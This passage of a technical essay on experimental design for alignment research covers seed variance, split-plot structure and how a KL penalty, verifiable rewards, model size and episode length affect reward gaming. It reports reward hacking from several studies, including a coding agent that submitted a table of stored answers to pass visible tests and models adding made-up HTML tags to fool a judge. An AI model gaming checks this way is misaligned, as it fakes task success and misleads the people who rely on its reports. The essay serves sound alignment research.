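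The team then changed the advice environment step by step to resemble therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Adding descriptions of the users' vulnerability and making the two groups of users write alike brought the correlation close to that in the therapy environment. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but also get better at detecting subtle signs that a user wants approval. The team made these changes in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show the effect of each one alone.

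Two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no safety training, did about as much harm in the therapy environment as the smallest chat models, so the apparent benefit of scale depends on safety training as well as on the environment. All the users were simulated. The eleven models also came from several families that differ in more than size, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of scale. The comparison between environments is stronger because it uses the same eleven models each time.

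Some behaviours may hardly appear in small models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code was more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and appeared consistently only above 200 billion parameters. It also found that stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided the problem. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. An experiment on small models could make a dataset look safe only because the models are too small to show the problem.

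### When a small model can stand in for a large one

There is some evidence that results from small models transfer well to larger ones. *Position* (2025) argues that AI companies should release small versions of their most capable models for outside researchers to study. It describes experiments with steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity. For behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, vectors learned on a small model and translated for a larger one usually came within 5 to 10 per cent of the performance of vectors learned on the larger model. This is encouraging for methods that a developer can move from one model to another and test there. It is weaker evidence that the effects of training choices transfer, because steering does not change the weights and training could affect a larger model differently.

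Training interventions have transferred less reliably across model sizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a special marker is present. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the marker present and tested it without the marker. In a 120-billion-parameter model, this cut the rate of harmful advice from 49 to 21 per cent. The benefit did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

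A developer who screened this method at 30 billion parameters might have dropped it, and one who tested it at 120 billion might have expected too much at 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the method is sensitive to training settings. If so, the best settings may change with model size, and using the same ones throughout would make the method look worse than it is. Tuning the settings separately at each size would help distinguish this from a real loss of effectiveness.

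A trend over several small models can also mislead, even when it is smooth. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, considers the effort needed to bring several risks down to a fixed level in a model of size N. If the effort for each risk r follows a power law, the total and its growth rate are

$$B(N)=\sum_r a_r N^{\alpha_r}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{eff}}=\frac{d\ln B}{d\ln N}=\sum_r w_r\,\alpha_r$$

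where w_r is the share of the total effort that risk r takes at size N. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{d\alpha_{\text{eff}}}{d\ln N}=\sum_r w_r\,\alpha_r^2-\Big(\sum_r w_r\,\alpha_r\Big)^2\;\ge\;0$$

This is the variance of the exponents, which can't be negative, so the growth rate never falls. As models get larger, the fastest-growing risk takes up a larger share of the effort. Suppose 90 per cent of the effort at the smallest size grows as N^0.4 and 10 per cent as N^1.2. A model 100 times larger would need 31 times the effort, but extrapolating from the total's initial growth rate of N^0.48 would predict only 9 times.

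Canale measured how much training it took to correct Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For false answers, the amount hardly changed with model size. For risky stated dispositions, it grew as N^0.48 overall, where N is the number of parameters, but the exponent rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. For sycophancy, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the amount grows more slowly than model size. Different risks can therefore follow different trends, so a developer should check each one separately.

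A small model is a reasonable stand-in for a larger one when it already shows the behaviour in question and the effect of the training choice has the same sign at several sizes. The developer should measure this within one family of models, with settings tuned at each size. Gao and colleagues came close to this in their over-optimisation experiments, where the fitted curves changed smoothly as the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Small models are also useful for finding combinations of training choices that make training collapse. But tests on narrower models can miss faults, as they did with a software fault Sengupta found that let the full-width model see the next token.

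An effect that changes sign between small and large models harms a screening experiment much more than one that changes only in magnitude. If a training choice lowers reward gaming by 10 points in a small model and by 5 in a large one, the developer still chooses the right level. But if the same choice raises reward gaming in the large model, the developer chooses the wrong level, and running more seeds on the small model only makes them more confident in it.

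The effect also has to pass through zero at some intermediate size. The average effect of consistency training on reward gaming was about −15 points at 8 billion parameters and +23 at 70 billion. If the effect were linear in the logarithm of size, it would be zero at about 19 billion. A developer who screened many factors at that size would find no effect and drop consistency training from the study, even though it has a large effect at both 8 and 70 billion.

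The best protection is to include model size as a factor in the screening design and choose generators that keep its interactions with the other factors separate. If large runs are too expensive, the developer can screen on small models and then rerun the most important comparisons at the largest affordable size. Testing the sign of one effect at that size takes only two combinations, each trained with enough seeds to tell a real reversal from chance.

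## How much identical training runs differ, and how many are needed

The number of seeds needed depends on how much runs of the same recipe differ, and they can differ widely in measures of honesty. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target by combining four numbers with arithmetic. They first fine-tuned it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed attempts that ended by admitting failure. They then trained it for 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, with no KL penalty. The alignment outcome was the share of failed answers in which the model admitted failure.

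The team repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times from the same fine-tuned model, changing only the seed. The rate at which the resulting models admitted failure ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points. Task success ranged only from 34.0 to 49.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The two measures were uncorrelated, so a developer could not use task scores to identify the runs with high admission rates. The admission rate was higher than the starting model's in ten runs and lower in the other ten.

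Each run's admission rate came from about 280 failed answers. If every run had the same true rate, sampling that many answers would give a standard deviation of only about 3 points. More test puzzles would therefore barely reduce the spread between runs, and an analyst who counted each answer, rather than each run, as an independent observation would be far too confident.

The spread also grew during training, from 6 points at step 15 to 14 at step 150 and 18.5 at step 300. A run's rank at step 150 was a poor predictor of its final rank. A short pilot would make the recipe look much more reproducible than it is.

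### Why runs of one recipe diverge

A seed changes the order of the puzzles and the answers that the model samples, but much smaller differences can also make runs differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how each batch of 32 answers was divided into smaller groups. All six divisions would give the same update in exact arithmetic, but admission ranged from 18.6 to 84.8 per cent, while task success stayed between 32.7 and 46.3 per cent. The standard deviation of the six admission rates is about 25 points, so rounding alone produced about as much spread as new seeds did.

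Repeating a run with every detail unchanged reproduced it exactly in all five attempts, so a useful repeat needs a new seed. Using the same seed for two recipes is a weak control, because any change to the recipe alters the calculations and could send training down a different path for reasons unrelated to the change itself.

Runs can start to diverge late in training. In each of eight tests, the team restored a saved state from partway through training and continued from it ten times with different random sampling. In the test with the widest spread, the final admission rate ranged from 11 to 88 per cent. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 percentage points, although in half of them the team measured the rate of a meaningless codeword instead of an admission.

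Another experiment suggests why task success is so much steadier. The team trained models to open some answers with "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to indicate when. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, the models from 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Behaviour that training specifies only loosely seems free to vary between runs, and many alignment outcomes are of this kind. Reward gaming could be either consistent or variable, because the reward reinforces an exploit once the model finds it, but finding it may be a matter of luck.

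### Runs needed for a main effect

The standard error of a two-level contrast from N runs is 2σ/√N, the square root of the variance derived for the full factorial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect Δ at the usual 5 per cent level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. (That is 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four estimates in five clear the threshold.) Solving for N gives

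$$N = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{31.4\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With σ = 18.5 points, detecting a 10-point change in admission takes 108 runs, 54 at each level. A 5-point change would take about 430. The table applies the same formula to the team's other experiments.

*Runs needed to detect a 10-point change in how often a model admits failure*

| Experiment | Standard deviation (points) | Runs |
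|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B | 18.5 | 108 |
| Countdown, OLMo 1B | 25.5 | 204 |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 28.1 | 248 |
| Shortest route through a grid, Qwen 1.5B | 34.9 | 382 |
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B, trained with PPO | 4.7 | 10 |

The formula gives 7 runs for the last row if σ is known, but estimating σ from so few runs raises the number needed to about 10. Ten runs would also be enough to detect a 10-point change in task success in the main experiment. A developer who used the spread in task success to plan an honesty experiment would therefore train about a tenth of the runs required.

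These standard deviations are uncertain too. A standard deviation of 18.5 from twenty runs is compatible with a true value from about 14 to 27, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 62 to 229. Results also don't vary this much under every training recipe. The PPO runs varied far less, but they also solved fewer puzzles, so the algorithm may not be the reason. Small tests with Gemma and Phi models, three runs each, did not show the large spread either.

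If admission rates are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same recipe will differ by 21 points on average. This makes single-run ablations unreliable. A developer who trained once with a component and once without it could easily see a 20-point difference even if the component does nothing.

### Why an interaction can need 16 times as many

Andrew Gelman argued in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) that studies designed around a main effect usually have far too little data to estimate interactions. He defines an interaction as the full difference between a treatment's effects in two groups. That difference involves four averages of N/4 observations each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, so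 matching the main effect's power takes 4² = 16 times the sample size.

A study with 80 per cent power to detect the main effect would have about 10 per cent power to detect such an interaction. The few statistically significant estimates of the interaction would average more than three times its true value.

The contrast used for the invented table halves that difference and its standard error, which becomes 2σ/√N, the same as for a main effect. The coding doesn't affect power, because the quantity to be detected is also halved. The cases below come from Gelman's later post explaining the claim, published in 2023 under the same title, with the contrast added.

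*How many times more runs an interaction needs than the main effect*

| Effects in the two groups | Main effect | Full difference | Contrast (half the difference) | Times as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |

The multiple is the square of the ratio of the main effect to the contrast. Baranger's *Interaction analyses* (2019) gives multiples of 4 for an interaction half the size of the main effect and 16 for one a quarter the size, which agrees with the table if "interaction" means the contrast. Much of the confusion about Gelman's number comes from mixing up the two definitions of "interaction".

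Gelman calculates the standard error but assumes the size of the interaction, with psychology and medicine in mind, where a treatment's effect is fairly stable across groups. In the invented table, the penalty's main effect is 10 points and its interaction with the verifiable reward is 8, so detecting that interaction takes only 1.6 times as many runs as detecting the main effect. The 4-point interaction with scale takes 6.25 times as many. With σ at 18.5, the larger interaction needs about 168 runs and the smaller about 671.

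Rich Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, simulated a case in which both main effects and the interaction had equal power. This required two treatments that did nothing alone and worked only together, which Jones calls contrived. It seems less contrived for training choices. On the patient-records benchmark used by Lee and colleagues, the task solutions had a main effect of 12 points, the interface practice had one of 19, and the interaction between them was 13. All three contrasts are also the same size when two safeguards are redundant, because either one alone provides the full effect. So a developer looking for redundancy can plan for a large interaction, while one looking for modest adjustments to a main effect should expect Gelman's arithmetic to apply.

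### When a factor changes the spread

The sample-size formula uses a fixed σ, but a training choice can change σ. Feng and colleagues trained 20 more Countdown models with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) applied only to answers that were correctly formatted but failed. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 18.9 points to 8.9. (The 18.9 comes from the same unpenalised models as the 18.5, with freshly sampled answers.) The average admission rate rose only from 62.6 to 68.4 per cent, a difference well within chance. Someone comparing only the averages would have concluded that the penalty did little except lower task success by 6 points.

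The reduced spread may matter more than the average to a developer who will release one model. If the rates are normally distributed, about a quarter of unpenalised runs would produce a model that admits fewer than half of its failures, compared with 2 per cent of penalised runs.

Some of the narrowing came from slower learning, but the penalty appears to do more than delay training. At step 150, when the unpenalised models solved about as many puzzles as the penalised ones did at the end, the unpenalised models had a standard deviation of 13.9. The penalty consistently reduced the spread, but its effect on capability depended on the setting. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the spread from 28.1 to 9.0 points over 19 pairs of runs, raised average admission from 32 to 80 per cent, and raised task success by 7 points. On the shortest-route task, it cut the spread by 70 per cent but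 lowered task success by 8 points.

Manufacturers have long run experiments to improve both a product's average quality and its consistency. *Split-Plot Designs* (Jones and Nachtsheim, 2009) describes tests of cake mixes to find a recipe that turns out well on average and varies little when customers use the wrong oven temperature.

To analyse the spread, the experimenter can compare logarithms of standard deviations:

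$$\hat{\lambda} = \ln s_{+} - \ln s_{-}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{\lambda}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\nu_{+}} + \frac{1}{2\nu_{-}}}$$

s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations among runs at the factor's high and low levels. Each ν is the degrees of freedom at that level, which is the number of runs minus the number of averages estimated from them. For the 20 penalised and 20 unpenalised runs, ν is 19 at each level, λ̂ is −0.75 and its standard error is 0.23. The standard deviation among penalised runs is therefore 47 per cent of that among unpenalised runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 74 per cent. The team calculated an interval of 26 to 75 per cent by resampling the runs.

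In a factorial experiment, the analyst subtracts each combination's average from its runs, then pools the remaining deviations at each level of the factor. Three runs of each of the sixteen combinations leave 16 degrees of freedom per level, which gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a factor that halves the spread. When the two levels have different standard deviations, the σ² in the formula for N is the mean of the two variances. Detecting a 10-point effect of this penalty on the average would therefore take about 70 runs instead of 108.

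With one run per combination, the analyst has to estimate spread from deviations from a fitted model, and any effect missing from the model can look like a change in spread. The invented table has no random error, but if we fit only its main effects, the remaining deviations are 2 points wherever V and S have the same sign and 6 points wherever they differ. Large models trained on verifiable rewards would then look unusually reproducible.

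A rate close to 0 or 100 per cent also has little room to vary, so a factor that pushes the average towards either end will reduce the spread automatically. A model of the log-odds separates the two changes:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + \delta K_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \tau_{K_i}^2\big)$$

Here p_i is the true admission rate of run i, K_i is its penalty level, δ is the penalty's effect on the average, and τ is the spread between runs, which can differ between the levels. The number of admissions among a run's failures is binomial with probability p_i. After Feng and colleagues made an adjustment of this kind, the spread under the penalty was still only 42 per cent of the spread without it in the smaller model and 24 per cent in the larger.

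### Estimating noise without repeats

An experimenter who trains each of sixteen combinations once and estimates all the effects has no data left to measure random error. The usual remedy is Lenth's method, which infers the error from the small effects, assuming that most of them are really zero. *Selecting significant effects in factorial designs* (Xampeny, Grima and Tort-Martorell, 2017) describes the steps. For normally distributed noise, the median absolute value is 0.67 standard deviations, so 1.5 times the median absolute effect gives a first estimate s₀ of the standard error. The analyst then discards effects larger than 2.5s₀, which are probably real, and takes 1.5 times the median absolute value of the rest as the final estimate.

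The assumption failed in Sengupta's five-switch study, and the estimate of σ was too high. With the first seed only, the median absolute effect on loss was 0.0094 nats, so s₀ was 0.0141. The calculation therefore excluded the three effects above 0.035, and the other twelve gave a standard error of 0.0102. The standard error for 16 runs is σ/2, so the estimate of σ for identical runs was about 0.020 nats. Sengupta then trained every combination again with a new seed, and one of them five times in all, which lowered the estimate to 0.0036.

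The first estimate of σ, inferred from the effects themselves, was nearly six times too large because many of the small effects were real. With that estimate, only three of the five changes had detectable effects. With σ measured from repeated runs, a fourth change and several interactions were also detectable. Pooling the repeats assumes equal noise in every combination. Combinations with the same seed also saw the same data, so their errors may be correlated. Even so, measuring σ from repeats is much better than inferring it from the effects under study.

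The problem is worse in the half fraction of the invented experiment. Its seven effects have absolute sizes of 0, 2, 4, 4, 8, 10 and 12 points. The median is 4 and no effect exceeds the cut-off of 15, so Lenth's method gives a standard error of 6 points even though the data have no random error. With Lenth's original threshold of 3.76 standard errors for eight runs, no effect would be significant.

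The main alternative is Yates's approach, which estimates the noise from interactions expected to be negligible, usually those among three or more factors. In Xampeny and colleagues' example of a credit-card mailing with four factors, this cut the estimated standard error from 11.4 to 5.2 and revealed two more effects. In their simulations, it did about as well as Lenth's method or better with sixteen runs, where it can use five such interactions, but Lenth's method was generally better with eight. Both methods fail on the earlier example of four redundant safeguards, because they treat its fifteen equal effects as noise and so detect none of them.

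### Runs that share a pretrained model

The arithmetic so far assumes that every run is independent. That assumption fails when model size is one of the factors, because few developers can pretrain a new model for each run. Developers instead pretrain one small model and one large one, then start many reinforcement-learning runs from each. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farm experiments in which a whole field had to share one irrigation method but could be split into plots with different fertilisers.

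Starting several reinforcement-learning runs from the same pretrained model saves a lot of compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and a reinforcement-learning run takes 1, sixteen runs from two pretrained models take 216 units, while sixteen runs that each have their own pretrained model take 1,616.

The price is a second source of error. Every run that starts from a particular pretrained model inherits its peculiarities, such as its data order or a quirk in how it handles refusals. If these shift the outcome by a random amount with variance σ_w², and m pretrained models are divided equally between the two sizes, the variances are

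$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{size}) = \frac{4\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{penalty}) = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

The shared shift cancels out of the penalty's effect, because the penalty varies within each pretrained model, but it doesn't cancel out of the effect of size. If σ = 18.5 points, N = 112 runs and σ_w = 10 points (a guess), the penalty's effect has a standard error of 3.5 points. With one pretrained model of each size, the standard error for size is 14.6 points, and more reinforcement-learning runs could not bring it below 14.1. The standard error falls to 10.6 with two models of each size and to 7.9 with four.

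One model per size also gives no way to estimate σ_w. The observed difference could come from size or from any other difference between the two models, and these effects can't be separated using these data.

Ignoring the structure can reverse an experiment's conclusions. Jones and Nachtsheim reanalyse a test of four coatings on steel bars at three furnace temperatures. The engineers heated the furnace six times, twice to each temperature, with four bars inside each time. Treating the 24 bars as independent makes temperature look highly significant (p = 0.003) and the coatings look not significant (p = 0.39). The correct analysis compares the effect of temperature with the variation between heatings, and the effect of the coatings with the variation between bars. Temperature is then not significant (p = 0.21), but the coatings (p = 0.002) and their interaction with temperature are.

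The standard analysis tests the interaction between size and the penalty against a smaller error than it uses for the main effect of size. This assumes that a model's peculiarities shift all of its runs equally. If they also change how the model responds to the penalty, an experiment with one model per size cannot separate that change from a real interaction with size. The assumption is doubtful for language models, given that consistency training had very different effects on sycophancy in two 8-billion-parameter models from the same family.

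The remedy is to use more pretrained models. Small models are cheap enough to pretrain several times with different seeds, which would at least give an estimate of σ_w. For large models, a developer can compare a small and a large model within each of several published families and treat the families as repeats.

The 20 Countdown runs shared a starting model too, so their spread of 18.5 points doesn't include any variation between starting models. A developer who repeated the whole recipe, including the fine-tuning, might see a wider spread.

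### More seeds or more combinations

With sixteen runs, a developer who repeats a half fraction instead of completing the full factorial gives up some interactions in return for a direct estimate of σ. With 32 runs, the developer can have both by running each of the sixteen combinations twice. This estimates every effect and, if the noise is similar across combinations, gives 16 degrees of freedom for error, as many as 17 runs of a single recipe, which would estimate no effects. For designs that repeat only some combinations, Groemping (2015) compares several ways to use the repeats and recommends plotting them alongside the effects, which also helps to check whether they were proper repeats.

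Running more seeds doesn't correct a flaw that every run shares. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and to stay aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team equalised the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice misaligned the model again. Repeating the original experiment with a hundred seeds would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Crossing answer length with the type of advice would have exposed the error by separating their effects.

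When runs vary as much as they did on Countdown, a fractional factorial saves few or no runs over the full factorial unless there are many factors. A developer with four factors who needs 108 runs to detect a 10-point main effect can run all sixteen combinations seven times, for 112 runs. A half fraction would need just as many runs for the same precision. With ten factors, a fraction is still essential, because running every combination even once would take 1,024 runs, far more than the main effects require.

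With sixteen runs at that level of noise, the smallest main effect a developer could reliably detect is about 26 points. Applying the penalty on failed answers in every run would bring this down to about 12, but the results would then hold only for recipes that include the penalty, and the developer could not estimate the penalty's effect.

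## Which training choices to cross first

With that much noise, a developer can look for only a few interactions and has to choose which pairs of factors to cross. A pair is worth crossing if rival explanations of why training on human feedback has worked predict different results for it, and if the result could change a decision about training. The main effect of a verifiable reward fails the first condition, because all four explanations are consistent with better checks reducing reward gaming.

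Crossing the KL penalty with the verifiable reward should come first. The explanations predict different interactions between the two, and many developers are already dropping the penalty on the assumption that recipes with test suites don't need it. Crossing episode length with the verifiable reward should come second. It would distinguish the explanations about as well, but there is almost no evidence on that pair. Model size belongs in the same experiment because it may change the other results.

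The explanations predict the direction of a contrast but not its size, so the experimenter has to decide how large a difference would matter. With σ at 18.5 points, it takes about 27 runs to distinguish two explanations whose predicted contrasts differ by 20 points.

In the tables of predictions below, "inferred" marks a prediction that follows from an explanation's reasoning but that no source states.

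### The KL penalty and the verifiable reward

*Predicted effect of a stronger penalty on reward gaming*

| Explanation | With a learned reward | With a verifiable reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Large reduction | Large reduction | Inferred |
| Easy checking | Large reduction | Little effect, unless the check is faulty | Lambert; exception inferred |
| Short episodes | Small reduction while episodes are short | Small reduction while episodes are short | Inferred |
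| Pretraining | Little effect | Little effect | Inferred |

The quality of the check matters when the penalty stays the same. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model, the verifier, marked each answer against a list of criteria. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected.

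Under the weak verifier, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent with no upward trend. But an accurate verifier could not make up for a poor list of criteria. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the criteria's weight rewarded including things, so the model learned to write long answers with more false claims. A penalty might have limited this, but the team did not vary it and trained each configuration only once.

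*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the crossing we need. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with and without a KL penalty. One reward was a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5.

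*Accuracy on held-out problems (%)*

| Model size | Reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Rule | 52.1 | 44.2 | −7.9 |
| 0.5 billion | Judge | 20.7 | 24.2 | +3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | Rule | 72.9 | 72.4 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | +53.6 |

The penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference under the rule, but helped under the judge. The larger model had scored 37.5 per cent before training, so training it against the judge without a penalty destroyed an ability it already had. The team saw models add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags to fool the judge. The interaction contrast is −16 points, larger in magnitude than the penalty's main effect of +12, which is good evidence for the easy-checking explanation.

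The size of that interaction depends heavily on the 1.9 per cent figure, which appears to come from a single run. The smaller model had three seeds per cell, and its results show the penalty's effects under the two rewards differing by 11.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. The interaction therefore doesn't depend on that one collapse. However, the experiment measured accuracy, which a model can lose without gaming its reward. The team's own method, which steers training away from regions where the reward changes steeply, did better than the penalty in all four cases, so a developer who needs some restraint has an alternative.

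With a pass-or-fail check, the penalty's apparent effect on gaming also depends on how gaming is defined. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 40 per cent of the time, a wrong answer that the check accepts 5 per cent of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives correct answers 61 per cent of the time and wrongly accepted ones 8 per cent. Lowering β to 0.1 raises these to 89 and 11 per cent. Weakening the penalty therefore seems to increase gaming if we count gamed answers as a share of all answers, but one in nine accepted answers is wrong at every β.

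Actual training can depart from this optimum in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a check that accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the gamed share of accepted answers from about 13 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, because the model learned from the other problems to avoid that answer. A penalty of β = 0.3 brought the share back to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, a common training algorithm raised the gamed share by 66 percentage points. A penalty should help in that case, since it pulls the model towards its starting behaviour.

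So the penalty may hurt when a check has scattered faults and help when one trick works everywhere. This could explain why Zhang found that exploitation didn't grow with a leaky test suite and no penalty, but nobody has tested this explanation on a full-sized language model.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method using only the model and the verifier's verdicts, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without losing correct ones. By the same argument, the amount of gaming can't be determined from the training record, so an experiment on the penalty needs an independent way to judge answers.

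### The KL penalty and model size

A larger model may need less anchoring because it starts with a better grasp of human norms, or more because it is better at exploiting any freedom it has. A developer who tunes β on a small model needs to know which is true before using the same value on a larger one.

*Predicted change in the penalty's benefit as the model grows*

| Explanation | Prediction | Basis |
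|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Grows | Inferred |
| Pretraining | Shrinks | Inferred |
| Easy checking | Grows with a learned reward, stays small with a verifiable one | Inferred |
| Short episodes | Stays small while episodes are short | Inferred |

The mathematics results fit the easy-checking prediction, since the penalty's benefit under the judge grew from 3.5 to 53.6 points. In a second experiment, Ackermann and colleagues used a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-nano, which also judged the final answers. They tuned the penalty separately for each model size.

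*How often the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer (%)*

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Change (points) | Change (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | +4.1 | +0.33 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | +5.9 | +0.32 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | +8.6 | +0.35 |

The benefit doubles in percentage points but is almost constant in log-odds, so most of the apparent interaction comes from the choice of scale. The team also stopped these runs early, based on the win rate during training. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping can have some of the same effect as the penalty, so it may have prevented the kind of collapse seen with the mathematics judge.

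Evidence on whether more capable models game their rewards more is mixed, even without the penalty. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can work out exactly which reasons matter. Training with a faulty reward that could not detect padding with irrelevant reasons lowered a Phi model's true score by 0.017 points (on a scale up to 1), which is within the noise. When they repeated the experiment after giving the same model more preliminary training, the drop was 0.087, because the model had to be fairly competent before it could exploit the fault.

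*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its models are rewarded for stating a claim as certain whether or not it is true, and the honest alternative is to produce a certificate that a program can check. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. Mahmoud and colleagues found no difference between model sizes. Under the weak medical verifier, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points in each of the models, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

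These results are compatible if greater capability makes both honest success and exploitation easier. Whether gaming rises or falls with model size would then depend on which of the two becomes easier faster on a given task. The effect of consistency training similarly reversed at 70 billion parameters. The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues stop at 3 billion parameters and measure accuracy or preference, so we still don't know how the penalty affects gaming or honesty in larger models.

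### Episode length and the verifiable reward

Developers are lengthening episodes to train agents. If length itself encourages agents to game the reward, developers should reward work over shorter spans. If the problem is instead that long work is hard to check, they should spend money on better checks.

*Predicted effect of longer episodes on reward gaming*

| Explanation | With a learned reward | With a reliable verifiable reward | Basis |
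|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | Increase | Increase | Inferred |
| Easy checking | Increase | Little effect | Inferred |
| KL penalty | Little effect at equal KL divergence | Little effect at equal KL divergence | Inferred |
| Pretraining | Little effect until training displaces the model's original character | Same | Inferred |

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined how gaming changes with task size. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, with reference solutions ranging from 1,500 lines for a small parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The study measured gaming as the gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

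The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the task, but the 90th-percentile gap between their visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000. One agent told to write a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. It had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it scored better on the visible tests.

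Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately and failed together, which may just mean that large programs are hard to write. Task length was also a rough predictor, with an R² of 0.21. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if inability causes much of the gap.

Zhao and colleagues did vary the quality of the check. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Better checks therefore don't reliably close the gap on long tasks, contrary to a simple version of the easy-checking explanation. However, the team varied the tasks given to finished agents and trained no models, whereas the short-episode explanation is about what models learn from being rewarded over longer spans.

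No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models at several episode lengths and compared an alignment outcome. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with several fixed limits on the number of interactions, and *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) did something similar for web agents, but both measured task performance. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists gaming over several turns as future work.

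The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which trained a model first on single replies and then on whole conversations with a simulated user. The model gamed its reward model in both settings, partly with the same tricks, such as asking several questions in one reply. This shows that longer episodes don't prevent gaming, but not whether they increase it, because switching to conversations changed the task as well as the episode length.

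### Model size and the amount of training

This crossing needs no extra runs if the developer saves each model at several points during training. The answer affects when to stop.

*Predicted onset of misbehaviour as training continues*

| Explanation | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Later in larger models, which have firmer norms | Inferred |
| KL penalty | At a similar KL divergence, whatever the size | Inferred |
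| Easy checking | Depends on what the training rewards, not on size | Inferred |
| Short episodes | No clear prediction | – |

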